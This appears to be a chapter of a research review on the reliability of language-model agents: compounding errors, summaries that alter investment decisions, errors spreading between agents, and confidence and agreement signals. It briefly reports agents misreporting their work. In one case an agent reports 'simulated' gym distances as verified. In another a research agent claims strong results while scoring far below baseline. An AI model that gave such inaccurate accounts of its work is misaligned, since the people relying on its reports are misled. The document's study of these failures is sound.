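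An action can affect later decisions by changing the agent's environment. Pakhomov and Nijkamp describe ChainSWE, a study in which coding agents tried to fix several bugs in the same software. Agents fixed 58.9% of bugs when the researchers reset the code to a correct state before each one, but only 36.5% when they worked from the code left by earlier repairs.

The history matters partly because models treat their own statements differently from those of other sources. In another experiment that Pakhomov and Nijkamp describe, researchers showed models identical wrong claims, presented either as the model's own earlier thought or as a message from a user, a tool or a memory store. Models openly corrected the claims 23 to 93 percentage points more often when the claims seemed to come from elsewhere. A model reviewing its own earlier work may therefore miss an error it would catch in work from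 another source.

### Compounding errors and recovery

If steps succeed independently with probability $p$, all $t$ of them succeed with probability $p^t$. The earlier calculation for a model with 97% accuracy at each step is one case of this formula. With 99% accuracy at each step, an agent has an 82% chance ($0.99^{20}$) of completing 20 steps without a mistake and a 50% chance of completing about 69. With 99.9% accuracy, it has a 50% chance of completing about 693, so a small improvement in accuracy allows much longer tasks.

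*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) uses this formula only as an illustration, because real agents can correct mistakes and their accuracy can change during a task.

Recovery makes the formula too pessimistic. Suppose an agent goes wrong on 1% of steps but, once it has gone wrong, has a 10% chance of repairing the damage at each later step. If $a$ is the chance of going wrong and $r$ is the chance of repair, the probability that the agent is on track after $t$ steps is

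$$\frac{r}{a+r} + \frac{a}{a+r}(1-a-r)^t.$$

After 20 steps, this agent is on track 92% of the time, compared with 82% for an agent that never recovers. The calculation holds only if mistakes can be undone, and a payment to the wrong person can't be.

When an agent tries to recover from outdated or missing information, it rescues some runs but spoils others that would have succeeded. *When Harnesses Lose the Signal* (2026) shows this with an experiment that leaves the agent's environment unchanged but gives the agent outdated information, or none, at one step. It then compares versions of the same run in which the agent continues as before, fetches the current information, or reconsiders its plan using what it already has.

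An error can also make later errors more likely. Sinha and colleagues gave models a list of common words, each with a number. On each turn, the model received one word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. All but the smallest models got the first turn right nearly every time. But by turn 15, even the best model in this test, Qwen3-32B, had made a mistake in more than half of its runs.

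To find out why, the researchers wrote artificial histories in which a chosen share of the model's earlier answers was wrong, and measured accuracy at turn 100. They counted an answer as right if the model added the correct number to its previous total, even if that total was wrong, so a planted error didn't automatically make the next answer wrong.

A long history alone reduced accuracy, which was lower at turn 100 than at the start even with no planted errors. Accuracy fell further as the share of planted errors rose. Models with more than 200 billion parameters handled a long correct history almost perfectly, but planted errors still made them less accurate. A likely reason is that training teaches models to continue a text in the way that fits it best, and another mistake fits well in a text full of mistakes.

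Letting the model reason before each answer removed the effect. With reasoning, Qwen3 models were equally accurate at turn 100 whether their earlier answers were all right or all wrong. Deleting old turns also helped, but this works only for tasks like the running total, where the latest answer contains everything the model needs. Asking models to check their previous answers did not fully solve the problem, and the checking used up the context window.

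These follow-on errors do not affect the chance of a flawless run, because they occur only after a first error. But anyone who puts an average accuracy into the formula will underestimate that chance, and the errors also make failed runs worse. Suppose an agent is 99% accurate until its first mistake and 80% accurate afterwards. It completes 20 steps without a mistake 82% of the time. But its average accuracy across all 20-step runs is about 97.3%, and $0.973^{20}$ is only 58%. If accuracy falls simply because the history is long, the chance of a flawless run does fall, and a calculation based on first-step accuracy overestimates it.

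Because the running total is an artificial task, Sinha and colleagues could control the errors precisely. They also read records of failed runs on more realistic tests and judged that 20% to 48% of the failures, depending on the test, resembled this pattern. These judgments are less certain because it is often debatable whether a step in a realistic task was right. *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (2026) reports a related weakness in models that write down a counter and read it back at every step. Inserting blocks of text into the context harmed the counter much more than it harmed the work on each item.

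### When a summary changes an investment decision

Many pipelines use one model to summarize a document and another to act on the summary. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *When Summaries Distort Decisions*, tested how often summarizing changes the decision. They collected 300 sections of quarterly filings in which management discusses results and 297 transcripts of earnings calls with investors, all from large US companies in the S&P 100. Models condensed each document into 20 bullet points, about 4% or 5% of its original length.

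A second model then read either the original or the summary and gave probabilities for three outcomes for the shares over the next quarter: bearish (a loss of more than 5%), bullish (a gain of more than 5%) and neutral (anything in between). Lee and colleagues averaged three readings of each text and took the most probable outcome as the decision. They repeated the experiment with two decision models, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and Claude Haiku 4.5. The table gives the average proportion of decisions that differed from the decision based on the original.

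| What the decision model read | Filings | Earnings calls |
|---|---|---|
| The original again | 7.0% | 5.7% |
| A plain summary | 31.5% | 24.9% |
| A summary written to keep context | 21.2% | 22.1% |
| A merger of two models' summaries | 25.6% | 21.7% |
| The better of two summaries, chosen by an audit | 19.5% | 19.9% |

The first row shows how often the decision changed without any summary. Plain summaries changed it more than four times as often. GPT-5.4-mini wrote the summaries for the second row, but all four models that Lee and colleagues tried as summarisers at least doubled the rate in the first row. In a smaller test with summaries of 5 to 40 bullet points, longer summaries brought the probabilities closer to those from the original, but the decisions still changed much more often than on rereading.

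#### Dropped caveats

A summary can change a decision without containing a false statement. In one earnings call, the defence company Lockheed Martin discussed Golden Dome, a possible source of new business, but said nobody could yet quantify it. One summary called Golden Dome and munitions the main new upside and left out the uncertainty. The decision model chose "bullish" after reading this summary, but "neutral" after reading the original.

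To see whether such omissions were common, Lee and colleagues had a model split the documents into individual facts and label each one as headline, context or background. Headline facts gave the main results, and context facts affected how a reader should interpret those results. Context made up 25% of the facts in the filings but only 9% of those in the plain summaries. Summaries of earnings calls kept most of the context, probably because the calls were shorter.

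The researchers then took the summaries that had changed a decision and added back some of the missing facts. For filings, restoring context returned the decision to the original in 37% of these cases. Adding the same number of background or randomly chosen facts did so in only 16% to 19%, so the extra length alone can't explain the result. The evidence is much weaker for earnings calls, where context restored 33% of decisions and the other facts restored 19% to 27%.

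The instructions for the plain summaries may have caused part of the loss. They required exactly one fact or figure per bullet point, so a caveat needed its own bullet point and could be left out in favour of a headline result. The improved instructions told the model to keep the comparisons and caveats that gave a figure its meaning. They also told it to preserve the direction of the original, and that another model would use the summary to choose between bearish, neutral and bullish. Because these changes were made together, the fall from 31.5% to 21.2% on filings doesn't show how much the caveats helped by themselves.

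#### The summariser's own tilt

The summariser also affected the direction of the error, with some models' summaries moving decisions towards bearish and others towards bullish. On average, summaries by two different models led to the same decision for only 75% of documents. Some of this disagreement comes from the decision models' own variation between runs, but they changed their decisions much less often when they reread an original document.

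This matters for anyone who replaces one model in a pipeline with another. A new summariser may be just as accurate as the old one by ordinary standards and still change later decisions. Running the old summariser repeatedly would not reveal its own bias either.

#### Auditing two summaries against the source

Lee and colleagues' remedy uses the disagreement between summarisers. GPT-5.4-mini and DeepSeek-V4-Flash each write a summary using the improved instructions. An agent finds points on which the summaries differ, searches the original for the relevant terms and reads short passages around them. It makes at least four such checks. It then chooses the summary that overstates the evidence less or, if they are similar on that measure, the one that covers the important points better. In the Lockheed Martin case, it chose the summary that kept the uncertainty about Golden Dome, and the decision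 stayed neutral.

The agent has to use one summary exactly as written. In early trials, Lee and colleagues let the agent edit the summary, but the edits tended to remove context and make the decisions less faithful to the source.

The audit contributed less than the improved instructions. With Gemini as the decision model, using the audit instead of random choice to pick between the same two summaries reduced the share of decisions that changed by 2.0 percentage points on filings and 3.7 points on earnings calls. Only the reduction on earnings calls was statistically clear. The difference between the audit and a single summary with the improved instructions was not clear for either type of document. With Claude as the decision model, even the audit's advantage over plain summaries was uncertain on earnings calls. The audit also raised the cost of processing the calls from $3.83 to $7.52.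 Improving the summary instructions is therefore a sensible first step for developers.

#### What counts as a better decision

Lee and colleagues compared each decision a model made from a summary with the one the same model made from the original filing. Nobody knows which was correct, so a changed decision is not necessarily a mistake. A model may overreact to a vivid sentence in a long filing, and a summary that omits that sentence could improve the decision.

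Lee and colleagues compared forecasts with real results in a commercial product that predicts share returns. With audited summaries, the correlation between predicted and actual returns was 8.3% higher than with the original documents and 23.8% higher than with plain summaries. This suggests that some summaries can help a forecaster more than the full document. But they report only relative changes, not the correlations themselves, and the test covered large companies' results over three quarters.

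The flip rates also combine the effects of information lost in the summary, randomness in the decision model and the peculiarities of the particular summary the model wrote, so they don't measure inconsistency between runs. A summariser that wrote the same poor summary every time could still change 31.5% of decisions. To measure randomness in the summariser, an experiment would need to have the same model summarise each document several times and then compare the resulting decisions.

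### Separating inherited differences from new ones

When a whole pipeline runs twice, its final decisions can differ because an earlier step gave a different output, or because the last step treated the same output differently. Let $u$ be the share of run pairs in which the earlier outputs differ. If the decisions then differ with probability $d_1$, and otherwise with probability $d_0$, the total disagreement is

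$$D = u\,d_1 + (1-u)\,d_0.$$

In the login alert example, suppose a second model reads the label and decides whether to lock the account. The first model gives its usual label 90% of the time, so two runs produce different labels in 18% of pairs. If the decisions differ in 60% of those pairs and in 7% of the others, the total is

$$0.18 \times 0.60 + 0.82 \times 0.07 = 0.165,$$

or about 17%. (These numbers are only an illustration.) Pairs with different labels are less than a fifth of the total but account for about two-thirds of the disagreement. Different labels do not always produce different decisions, because the second model may see other evidence that settles the matter.

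A perfectly consistent first step would reduce disagreement to 7% only if the alerts that receive different labels were otherwise like the rest. They are probably harder, and the second model's decisions on them might vary even if the label never changed. A researcher can check by giving the second model both labels for the same alert, several times each. If its decisions differ as often when the label is the same as when it changes, making the label consistent will do little to reduce disagreement.

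The formula also shows how a pipeline can be more consistent than its first step. In this example, the labels differ in 18% of pairs and the decisions in slightly fewer. The decisions might hardly differ at all if the second step ignored the label and used only reliable evidence. But if the second step amplified small differences, the decisions could vary widely even when the first step was a summariser whose outputs were nearly identical.

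### Errors passed between agents

A later agent in a pipeline may correct an earlier agent's mistake or build on it. Jamshidi, Moradi Dakhel and colleagues (2026), in *Hallucination Cascade*, ran 500 chains of two or three models on ten topics, such as photosynthesis and the Roman Empire. Each model saw the original question and everything the earlier models had written. The researchers split the texts into individual claims and tracked false or unsupported ones from one model to the next. The next model corrected or weakened such a claim in 54.6% of cases and made it worse in 7.3%.

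In another 15.2% of cases, the next model deleted the claim or overcorrected, for instance by distorting something true. In the three-model chains, the average score for unsupported content fell from 0.422 to 0.272, but factual accuracy also fell, from 78.9% to 76.9%.

The experiment can't show that a longer chain caused the improvement. The averages for each model match the averages for each position exactly, which implies that GPT-5.3 always wrote first, DeepSeek-V3 second and LLaMA-3-70B third. The last text may have scored better because LLaMA wrote it. Changing the order of the models would help distinguish the effect of position from the effect of the model.

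Agents corrected errors much less often in *From Spark to Fire* (Xie, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), which planted an error that later agents had little reason to doubt. The researchers tested six popular programs for coordinating agents and gave the first agent instructions that included an outdated notice about moving a data source. In five of the six programs, every agent eventually repeated the notice or relied on it. Some of these teams included an agent assigned to review the others' work.

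The two results are compatible. A model that knows about photosynthesis can recognise a false claim about it, but it can't tell from general knowledge where a company keeps its data. A reviewer given only the first agent's account can check whether the work fits that account but not whether the account is out of date.

How far an error spread also depended on the team's structure. In two of the programs, a central agent coordinates the rest. An error planted in the central agent reached the whole team, while one planted in an outer agent reached 9.7% of the team in one program and 15.9% in the other. Where agents all share messages, each one may receive the same error several times. Xie and colleagues model this by assuming that each agent that has adopted the error has an independent chance $\beta$ of passing it on. With $k$ such agents, the chance that at least one passes it on is $1-(1-\beta)^k$,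 the same form as pass@k. They estimated $\beta$ at 0.37 for this kind of team, so at least one of three such agents would pass on the error about 75% of the time in a single round.

They also argue that errors become harder to reverse as work proceeds, but their evidence doesn't establish this. They measured how much work the error had affected before someone intervened, and that amount naturally grows with time. A better test would compare how often early and late corrections succeed.

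Agents can also become more accurate after reading wrong messages. In a small test by Zheng, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Reliability of Multi-agent Systems*, one strong model exchanged answers with six weaker ones. When all seven could communicate, their average accuracy rose from 63% to 81% on mathematics questions and from 27% to 74% on a safety test. The strong model's position mattered here too. On the safety test, accuracy rose from 34% to 94% when the strong model was at the centre of the network, but only from 23% to 34% when a weak model was. The researchers used only ten questions per task, and chose them because strong and weak models performed differently on them.

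These experiments show that correction is possible, but agents often fail to use the evidence they have. In *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) examined 95 failed runs by teams of agents. In the larger of their two collections, the original error typically appeared 18% of the way through a run, which is consistent with the early divergence other researchers saw in repeated runs. In 68 of the 95 runs, evidence in the record contradicted the error before the run ended, but agents acted on it in only seven. In 19 others, an agent acknowledged the problem and carried on. For example, one agent noted that the distances to some gyms were "simulated" but still reported the gyms as verified.

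Noticing that something had gone wrong did not help much either. Agents or their tools flagged a problem in 29 runs, and some response followed in 34, usually a retry or a new plan. No response fully removed the original error. The agent typically changed its next action but kept the false belief behind it, so the same problem returned in another form.

These figures are weak evidence of how often agents recover in general, because Wang and colleagues studied only failed runs, leaving out those in which an agent fixed its mistake and succeeded. Claude, a language model, did the classification, and the researchers had no second set of human judgments to compare it with. In 59% of the 88 runs where people had previously marked the decisive mistake, Claude's choice was within one step of theirs.

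Claude also judged that an independent reviewer who read the neglected evidence could have caught the error in 74% of the runs, and that returning the agent to its state just before the error would have been enough in 37%. In most of the runs where returning to that state would not have been enough, the fault lay in the plan or the instructions, so the agent would probably have repeated the error. Nobody has yet rerun these tasks with the remedies in place.

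## Tests of whether confidence predicts errors

A mistake does less harm if it comes with a low confidence score that people see before acting. In selective prediction, a system answers only when its score passes a threshold, and otherwise abstains or asks a person. Coverage is the share of questions it answers. A stricter threshold lowers coverage and should raise accuracy on the questions still answered, if correct answers tend to get higher scores than wrong ones. This property, called discrimination, has improved less than calibration in recent agents, according to Rabanser and colleagues.

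### Four sources of confidence

| Signal | Access needed | Extra work for each task |
|---|---|---|
| Token probabilities | Probabilities from the model's provider | None |
| Stated percentage | Text only | At most one short request |
| Semantic entropy | Text, and a way to compare meanings | Several sampled answers |
| Agreement across runs | Text, and a safe way to repeat the task | Several complete runs |

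Token probabilities are the confidence signal that needs the least extra computation, because the model already calculates them to generate its answer. Multiplying the probabilities of all the tokens in an answer gives the probability of that exact text. This gives long answers low scores. For example, ten tokens with a probability of 0.9 each give 0.35. Researchers often use the geometric mean instead, which is 0.9 in this example. Not every provider releases token probabilities. *Absurd World* (2026), a test of reasoning, used OpenAI and Google models for its analysis of token probabilities because those companies supply them.

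Asking for confidence as a percentage works with any model that can follow instructions. Semantic entropy and agreement across runs measure how much the results vary when the model tries again. Semantic entropy usually compares answers to a single question, while agreement can also compare the tools an agent used. Repeating a whole run isn't always safe, because three runs of an agent that issues refunds could pay a customer three times unless the developer uses a test copy of the system.

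### Semantic entropy on ten answers

Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar introduced semantic entropy in 2023 to measure uncertainty about meaning and ignore differences in wording. *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) describes the usual procedure. The model answers the same question several times, and a second model checks whether each answer implies the other. Two answers go into the same group if the implication holds in both directions. If $p_c$ is the share of answers in group $c$, the entropy is

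$$H = -\sum_c p_c \log_2 p_c.$$

Suppose a model is asked ten times which party Hawaii's sixth governor belonged to. It names the Republicans six times, in wordings such as "Republican", "the GOP" and "She was a Republican". It names the Democrats three times and says once that she was an independent.

| Meaning | Answers | Share | Contribution in bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Republican | 6 | 0.6 | 0.442 |
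| Democrat | 3 | 0.3 | 0.521 |
| Independent | 1 | 0.1 | 0.332 |
| Total | 10 | 1 | 1.295 |

The entropy would be 0 if all ten answers had the same meaning and 3.32 bits if they had ten different meanings. A measure that compared exact text would also give 3.32 bits if all ten answers used different words, even though six of them have the same meaning. This example only counts answers, but *UProp* (Duan, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2025) describes a version that adds up the probabilities the model assigned to the texts in each group, which requires access to token probabilities.

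Sampling can reveal uncertainty that token probabilities miss. In an example from *Do small language models know what they don't know?* (2026), a small model chose option D on a multiple-choice question with a token entropy of zero, which suggests complete certainty. Five samples gave D, A, B, D and C, with a semantic entropy of 1.922 bits. Because this exceeded its threshold, the system passed the question to a larger model, which correctly chose B. However, a model almost certain of D would almost always sample D at the same settings, so the samples probably came from different settings or a different prompt.

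Low entropy doesn't mean that an answer is correct. On TruthfulQA, the test of common misconceptions, *The Confidence Manifold* reports an AUROC of only 0.58 for semantic entropy. A model that has learned a misconception repeats it confidently. Long reasoning doesn't remove the problem. *What Characterizes Effective Reasoning?* (2025) cut off two models' reasoning at various points and sampled eight final answers at each. The answers varied less as the reasoning went on, but entropy ended up low for both right and wrong answers.

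In *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents*, Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026) point out a further difficulty with agents. Software can judge whether two sentences mean the same thing from the sentences alone, but whether two actions are equivalent depends on their consequences. For example, refunding a customer's card and giving store credit for the same amount may be interchangeable under one company's policy but not under another's.

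### Agreement across runs of a search agent

In *When Agents Disagree With Themselves*, Mehta (2026) tested agreement on a simple agent with three tools, which searched for document titles, retrieved a document and submitted the final answer. The agent answered 200 questions from HotpotQA, which require facts from more than one Wikipedia article. Each question came with ten paragraphs, only two of them relevant. Mehta ran four models ten times on each question at temperature 0.7, 8,000 runs in total.

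Ten runs on the same question produced an average of 2.3 to 4.2 distinct action sequences, depending on the model. Accuracy was 82% to 87% on questions where a model used one or two sequences, and 41% to 65% where it used four or more.

These figures depend on real variation between runs. Gemini 3 Pro at first appeared almost perfectly consistent, repeating the same actions in more than 99% of runs, because the service did not fully apply the temperature setting. Mehta had to set top-p to 0.95 as well to correct this.

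Mehta compared how well agreement and stated confidence detected wrong answers on 100 of the questions, using five runs from each of three models. After every run, the model rated its confidence from 0 to 100. The table shows the AUROC for each signal.

| Model | Agreement | Stated confidence | Both combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.65 | 0.52 | 0.65 |
| GPT-5 | 0.73 | 0.55 | 0.73 |
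| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.74 | 0.48 | 0.70 |

Stated confidence barely predicted errors, and adding it to agreement did not improve the predictions. The sample is small, so the result for Claude could be chance. If about 20 of the 100 answers were wrong, an AUROC of 0.65 has a margin of error of roughly ±0.13. Agreement did better for all three models, which is more convincing. Even an AUROC of 0.74 is weak for flagging errors, because when a wrong answer is paired with a correct one, the wrong one ranks higher about a quarter of the time.

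Whether runs took the same action at the second step predicted failure poorly, with an AUROC of 0.49 to 0.60, so a developer would need to let the runs finish before comparing them.

#### Answering only when three runs agree

Mehta then used all 200 questions to compare returning the most common answer from three runs with answering only if all three matched.

| Model | Accuracy of one run | Majority of three | Only when three agree | Questions answered |
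|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 81.5% | 82.2% | 87.8% | 61.8% |
| GPT-5 | 79.6% | 80.1% | 88.1% | 55.2% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 73.6% | 75.6% | 87.2% | 53.8% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 72.2% | 72.3% | 73.4% | 64.7% |

Abstaining raised accuracy by 6 to 14 percentage points for Claude, GPT-5 and Llama, but it also discarded many correct answers. The figures imply that a single run of Claude would have been right on about 71% of the questions where the three-run rule led it to abstain. Someone has to answer those questions another way, so the rule makes sense only if a wrong answer is much worse than a missing one.

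A single Gemini run would have correctly answered about 70% of the declined questions, only slightly below the 73.4% accuracy on the rest. Mehta's suggested explanation, that Gemini gave too many consistent wrong answers, is doubtful because the study counted such answers in 9% of Gemini's results and 10% of Claude's.

Comparing actions instead of answers worked much better for Gemini. It used one or two action sequences on 122 of the 200 questions, and its accuracy on those was 86.5%. A rule based on action sequences would have answered 61% of questions at about the accuracy of the other models. But the rule would have needed ten runs per question, and choosing it after seeing the results makes it look better than it would on new questions.

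All of these accuracy figures use lenient scoring, which counts an answer as correct if it contains the reference answer or is contained in it. When Mehta required an exact match, Claude's accuracy fell from 81.5% to 43.6%, but models were still more accurate on questions where they were consistent.

#### Consistent wrong answers

A rule that flags disagreement between runs can't catch an error that the agent makes on every run. On 5.5% to 10% of questions, depending on the model, the agent used at most two action sequences across its runs and its most common answer was wrong. Claude was this consistent on 77.5% of questions, and was both consistent and right on 67.5%. If a filter kept only the consistent questions, Claude's answers would be right on 87% of them.

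Requiring more matching runs improves accuracy only slightly. When Mehta required five matching answers instead of three, Claude's accuracy rose from 87.8% to 88.4% and its coverage fell from 61.8% to 55.4%. GPT-5 reached 90.2% accuracy but answered only 48.1% of questions.

Repeated errors also limit voting, which added between 0.1 and 2.0 points with three runs. If an agent gives the right answer 60% of the time and the same wrong answer the rest of the time, a vote among three runs is right 64.8% of the time. If the agent is right only 40% of the time, voting lowers its accuracy to 35.2%. With ten runs, voting raised Llama's accuracy by 4.4 points and lowered Gemini's by 0.4. Llama probably gained the most because only a quarter of its errors left after voting were consistent, compared with 61% for Claude.

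#### The effect of difficulty

As with Yagubyan's office tasks, hard questions may cause both disagreement and errors. To check, Mehta divided the questions into easy, medium and hard ones according to the four models' average accuracy. Among the 132 easy questions, Gemini was 16.5 points more accurate on those it answered consistently, Llama was 11.2 points more accurate and GPT-5 was 6.8 points more accurate, but Claude showed no such advantage.

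On the 36 hard questions, three of the four models were slightly less accurate when they were consistent. Part of this came from the scoring, which rejected "Pasek and Paul" because the reference answer was "Pasek & Paul". This pattern disappeared when Mehta scored answers by how many words they shared with the reference.

After a statistical adjustment for difficulty, the number of action sequences still correlated moderately with accuracy for Gemini (−0.49) and weakly for GPT-5 and Llama (−0.16 each), but not for Claude. The paper's summary that the link remains after controlling for difficulty is therefore true of three of the four models, and only weakly for two of those. However, the adjustment may be too strong, because the difficulty measure includes each model's own accuracy.

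This confounding may not matter to someone who only wants a warning that an answer could be wrong. If disagreement just identifies hard questions, it still shows which answers a person should check. But in that case, an estimate of difficulty that needs less compute than several complete runs might work as well.

#### What three matching runs can prove

Mehta also gives a statistical bound on how far the observed agreement may lie from an agent's true tendency to repeat its most common answer. With $k$ independent runs, the bound states that the difference is at most

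$$\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2k}}$$

with a probability of at least $1-\delta$. For 95% certainty, $\delta$ is 0.05. With three runs, the formula gives 0.78, so even unanimous agreement guarantees only that the agent gives that answer at least 22% of the time. The margin is 0.43 with ten runs and 0.30 with 20. Reducing it to 0.1 takes 185 runs.

The formula is cautious, but even a direct calculation shows that three runs prove little. An agent with a 37% chance of giving a particular answer will give it three times in a row about 5% of the time. Mehta acknowledges that the bound is vacuous at three runs and relies on the measured accuracy instead. The proof also treats the most common answer as fixed in advance, although the runs determine it. The bound concerns only repetition, so it doesn't guarantee that an answer is correct.

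The same limit applies to Mehta's comparison with conformal prediction, a method that uses questions with known answers to choose a threshold. Both approaches used the same agreement score, so they were likely to give similar results, and they did. Mehta counts this in favour of agreement, which needs no questions with known answers. A developer can apply the three-run rule without known answers, but would have to check some answers to find out whether its accuracy is 87% or 73%.

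Mehta repeated part of the study on 50 coding tasks. The four models ranked in the same order as before by how much the length of their runs varied. The paper reports success rates for only ten of these tasks, so the experiment can't show whether agreement also predicts errors in coding.

### From one step to a whole task

Agents make many decisions in a run, and accurate confidence in each decision doesn't guarantee accurate confidence in the whole task. Lin and colleagues show this with a two-step agent whose steps both depend on the same coin toss. Each step succeeds half the time, so 50% confidence in either step is perfectly calibrated. If both steps succeed on heads, the task succeeds 50% of the time. If the first succeeds on heads and the second on tails, the task never succeeds. Multiplying the two confidence scores gives 25% in both cases.

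To see how steps depend on each other, Lin and colleagues ran agents on ALFWorld, a set of simulated household tasks with a limit of 50 steps. They counted a step as correct if it did not take the agent further from its goal. For Qwen3.5-9B, multiplying the success rates of the first 20 steps gave a 49% chance that all of them were correct, but the true figure was 62%. Over 50 steps, the product was 14% and the true figure was 27%. Errors tended to occur in the same runs, which left more runs without any than if errors had been independent.

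Multiplying the confidence scores of answers in a chain also magnifies overconfidence. In another experiment, models answered chains of four unrelated questions, and the average gap between confidence and accuracy was 16 to 20 points for single answers but 36 to 53 points for whole chains. Where Lin and colleagues could separate the causes, nearly all of the overestimate came from overconfidence in single answers rather than dependence between them.

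An agent can avoid the multiplication by directly estimating its chance of completing the task, but these estimates were often worse. Lin and colleagues asked the agent for an estimate at every step and compared the average estimate with the success rate of the runs that reached that step. A positive number in the table means the agent was overconfident.

| Model and task | Gap early in the run | Gap late in the run |
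|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B, HotpotQA | −10 points | +29 points |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, HotpotQA | +25 points | +61 points |
| Qwen3.5-9B, household tasks | −12 points | +42 points |
| Llama-3.1-8B, household tasks | +30 points | +83 points |

The late figure for Gemini comes from only 13 estimates. Averaging over the whole run hides this pattern because early underconfidence can cancel out later overconfidence.

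On the household tasks, successful runs tended to finish early, while failing runs continued towards the 50-step limit. The number of steps taken therefore predicted failure well, with an AUROC of 0.76 for Qwen and 0.77 for Llama. Stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.53 for Qwen and 0.29 for Llama. Llama's result was worse than chance because its average stated confidence rose from about 60% early in a run to more than 83% near the end, when most of the remaining runs were failing. On HotpotQA, where runs lasted only about three steps, Gemini's stated confidence was more informative than the step count.

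Recalibration, which adjusts scores to match observed success rates, did not make Llama's estimates useful for predicting errors. It reduced the calibration error almost to zero, but only by assigning nearly every case the same 11% chance of success. The AUROC was then 0.50.

### Overconfidence before, during and after a task

Coding agents show similar overconfidence. *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026) used 100 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, which require changes to several files in real software projects. For each task, one agent wrote a solution and a second agent based on the same model estimated the chance that it was correct. The second agent could read the code but not run it.

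| Model | Average estimate | Actual success | AUROC after the task | AUROC before the task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 73% | 35% | 0.58 | 0.62 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 77% | 22% | 0.51 | 0.53 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 61% | 27% | 0.55 | 0.64 |

The last column comes from estimates made before any work began. These distinguished successes from failures slightly better than estimates made with the finished solution available, but the differences are too small to be conclusive. Kaddour and colleagues suggest that a plausible solution distracts the evaluator from the difficulty of the task. In one case, an evaluator gave a 45% chance of success beforehand because the agent would need to know the exact name of a browser setting. Another evaluator gave 82% after seeing the agent's solution, which looked tidy but failed.

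Estimates made during the work fell as it went on, but by almost the same amount in successful and failed runs. Claude's average estimate dropped from 58% a quarter of the way through to 17% at the three-quarter point, which was below its true success rate. Estimates rose on household tasks, so there is no general rule for whether confidence rises or falls. In both experiments, these changes did little to identify the runs that would fail.

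Instructions to look for bugs reduced overconfidence. The average gap between confidence and success fell from 42 to 30 points for GPT and from 37 to 24 for Claude. The cost of each review rose from $0.23 to $0.52. For GPT, the new instructions lowered all estimates by a similar amount, which a recalibration formula could do better and more cheaply. For Claude, they lowered the estimates more on failed solutions and raised the AUROC from 0.55 to 0.64, though this could be chance with only 100 tasks.

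Agreement among different models was no more reliable. Before the work began, all three models made the same prediction of success or failure on 87% of tasks, but only 13% of those shared predictions were correct.

Other studies find similar gaps between confidence and results. In *Last Step Matters* (2026), agents' average confidence was 77% halfway through long tasks and 65% at the end, but only 31% of the runs succeeded. *ResearchGym* (2026) describes a research agent that changed its code and predicted substantial improvement without first running a check. Later in the run, it said its work was in a strong state when its average score was about 17, compared with 3,395 for the baseline.

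### Methods that follow the whole run

*Confidence Laundering in Agent Systems* (2026) divides methods for estimating confidence in a whole run into those that pool the scores from separate steps and those that model how uncertainty passes from one step to the next.

UProp models how uncertainty passes between steps. Suppose an agent chooses between two databases at random and then copies the answer it finds. It has no doubt while copying, but if the databases disagree, the answer still depends on the earlier choice. Duan and colleagues divide the uncertainty about a decision $y_t$ into a part that belongs to the step itself and a part inherited from earlier decisions. In simplified form,

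$$H(y_t) = H(y_t \mid y_1,\ldots,y_{t-1}) + I(y_t;\, y_1,\ldots,y_{t-1}).$$

The first term is the entropy that remains once the earlier decisions are known. The second, called mutual information, is the amount by which knowing them reduces the entropy. In the database example, the first term is 0 and the second is 1 bit.

Calculating the inherited uncertainty exactly would require exploring every possible path. UProp approximates it by running the agent ten times and sampling ten possible decisions at each step. If the sampled decisions differ widely from the one the agent took, the next step inherits more uncertainty. The method takes a lot of compute, since ten runs of ten steps require 1,000 sampled decisions.

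*Agentic Confidence Calibration* (Zhang, Xiong and Wu, 2026) presents Holistic Trajectory Calibration, which calculates 48 features from token probabilities across the whole run, such as how uncertain the model was at the first and last steps and how sharply its confidence changed in between. A simple statistical model, trained on past runs marked as successes or failures, then turns these features into a probability of success. The table compares both methods with the best simpler method in the same test.

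| Method and test | AUROC of the best simpler method | AUROC of the new method |
|---|---|---|
| UProp, operating-system tasks | 0.748 | 0.771 |
| UProp, StrategyQA | 0.593 | 0.628 |
| Holistic Trajectory Calibration, SimpleQA | 0.699 | 0.752 |
| Holistic Trajectory Calibration, GPQA | 0.649 | 0.706 |
| Holistic Trajectory Calibration, Humanity's Last Exam | 0.628 | 0.644 |

The UProp rows are averages over five models, and for some of those models a simpler method did better. The gains in discrimination are modest in every row. Zhang and colleagues improved calibration far more. On Humanity's Last Exam, the average gap between confidence and accuracy was 66 points for stated confidence and 3 points for their method. On a difficult exam, a statistical model can achieve much of this improvement by learning that the agent usually fails, which doesn't help identify the correct answers.

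Such a model may also fail on new kinds of task. When Zhang and colleagues trained it on the simple factual questions of SimpleQA and tested it on the science questions of GPQA, its calibration error was 30 points, compared with 10 when they trained it on GPQA. A version trained on seven datasets transferred better. On GAIA, which was not among them, its calibration error was 12 points, compared with 14 for a version trained on GAIA, though its AUROC was worse (0.65 against 0.69).

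An earlier method, SAUP, combines the uncertainty of individual steps, giving some more weight than others. According to *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026), it improved AUROC by up to 20% over methods that looked only at the final step. The same paper notes that SAUP and UProp depend on resources that users of commercial models often lack, such as token probabilities, repeated sampling or past runs labeled as successes or failures.

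#### A comparison on the same tasks

*Beyond Single-Turn Confidence* (Bouchard and Chauhan, 2026) compared several kinds of confidence score on the same runs. The study used five models and four sets of tasks, including customer-service tasks for airlines, shops and telephone companies. Each agent did every task once at temperature zero, and the researchers tested how well each score predicted whether that run succeeded. They ran each task three more times to measure agreement.

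| Source of confidence | Extra runs | Average AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement between actions | 3 | 0.71 |
| The model's assessment of its own run | 0 | 0.69 |
| Agreement between outcomes, judged by another model | 3 | 0.69 |
| Token probabilities | 0 | 0.63 |
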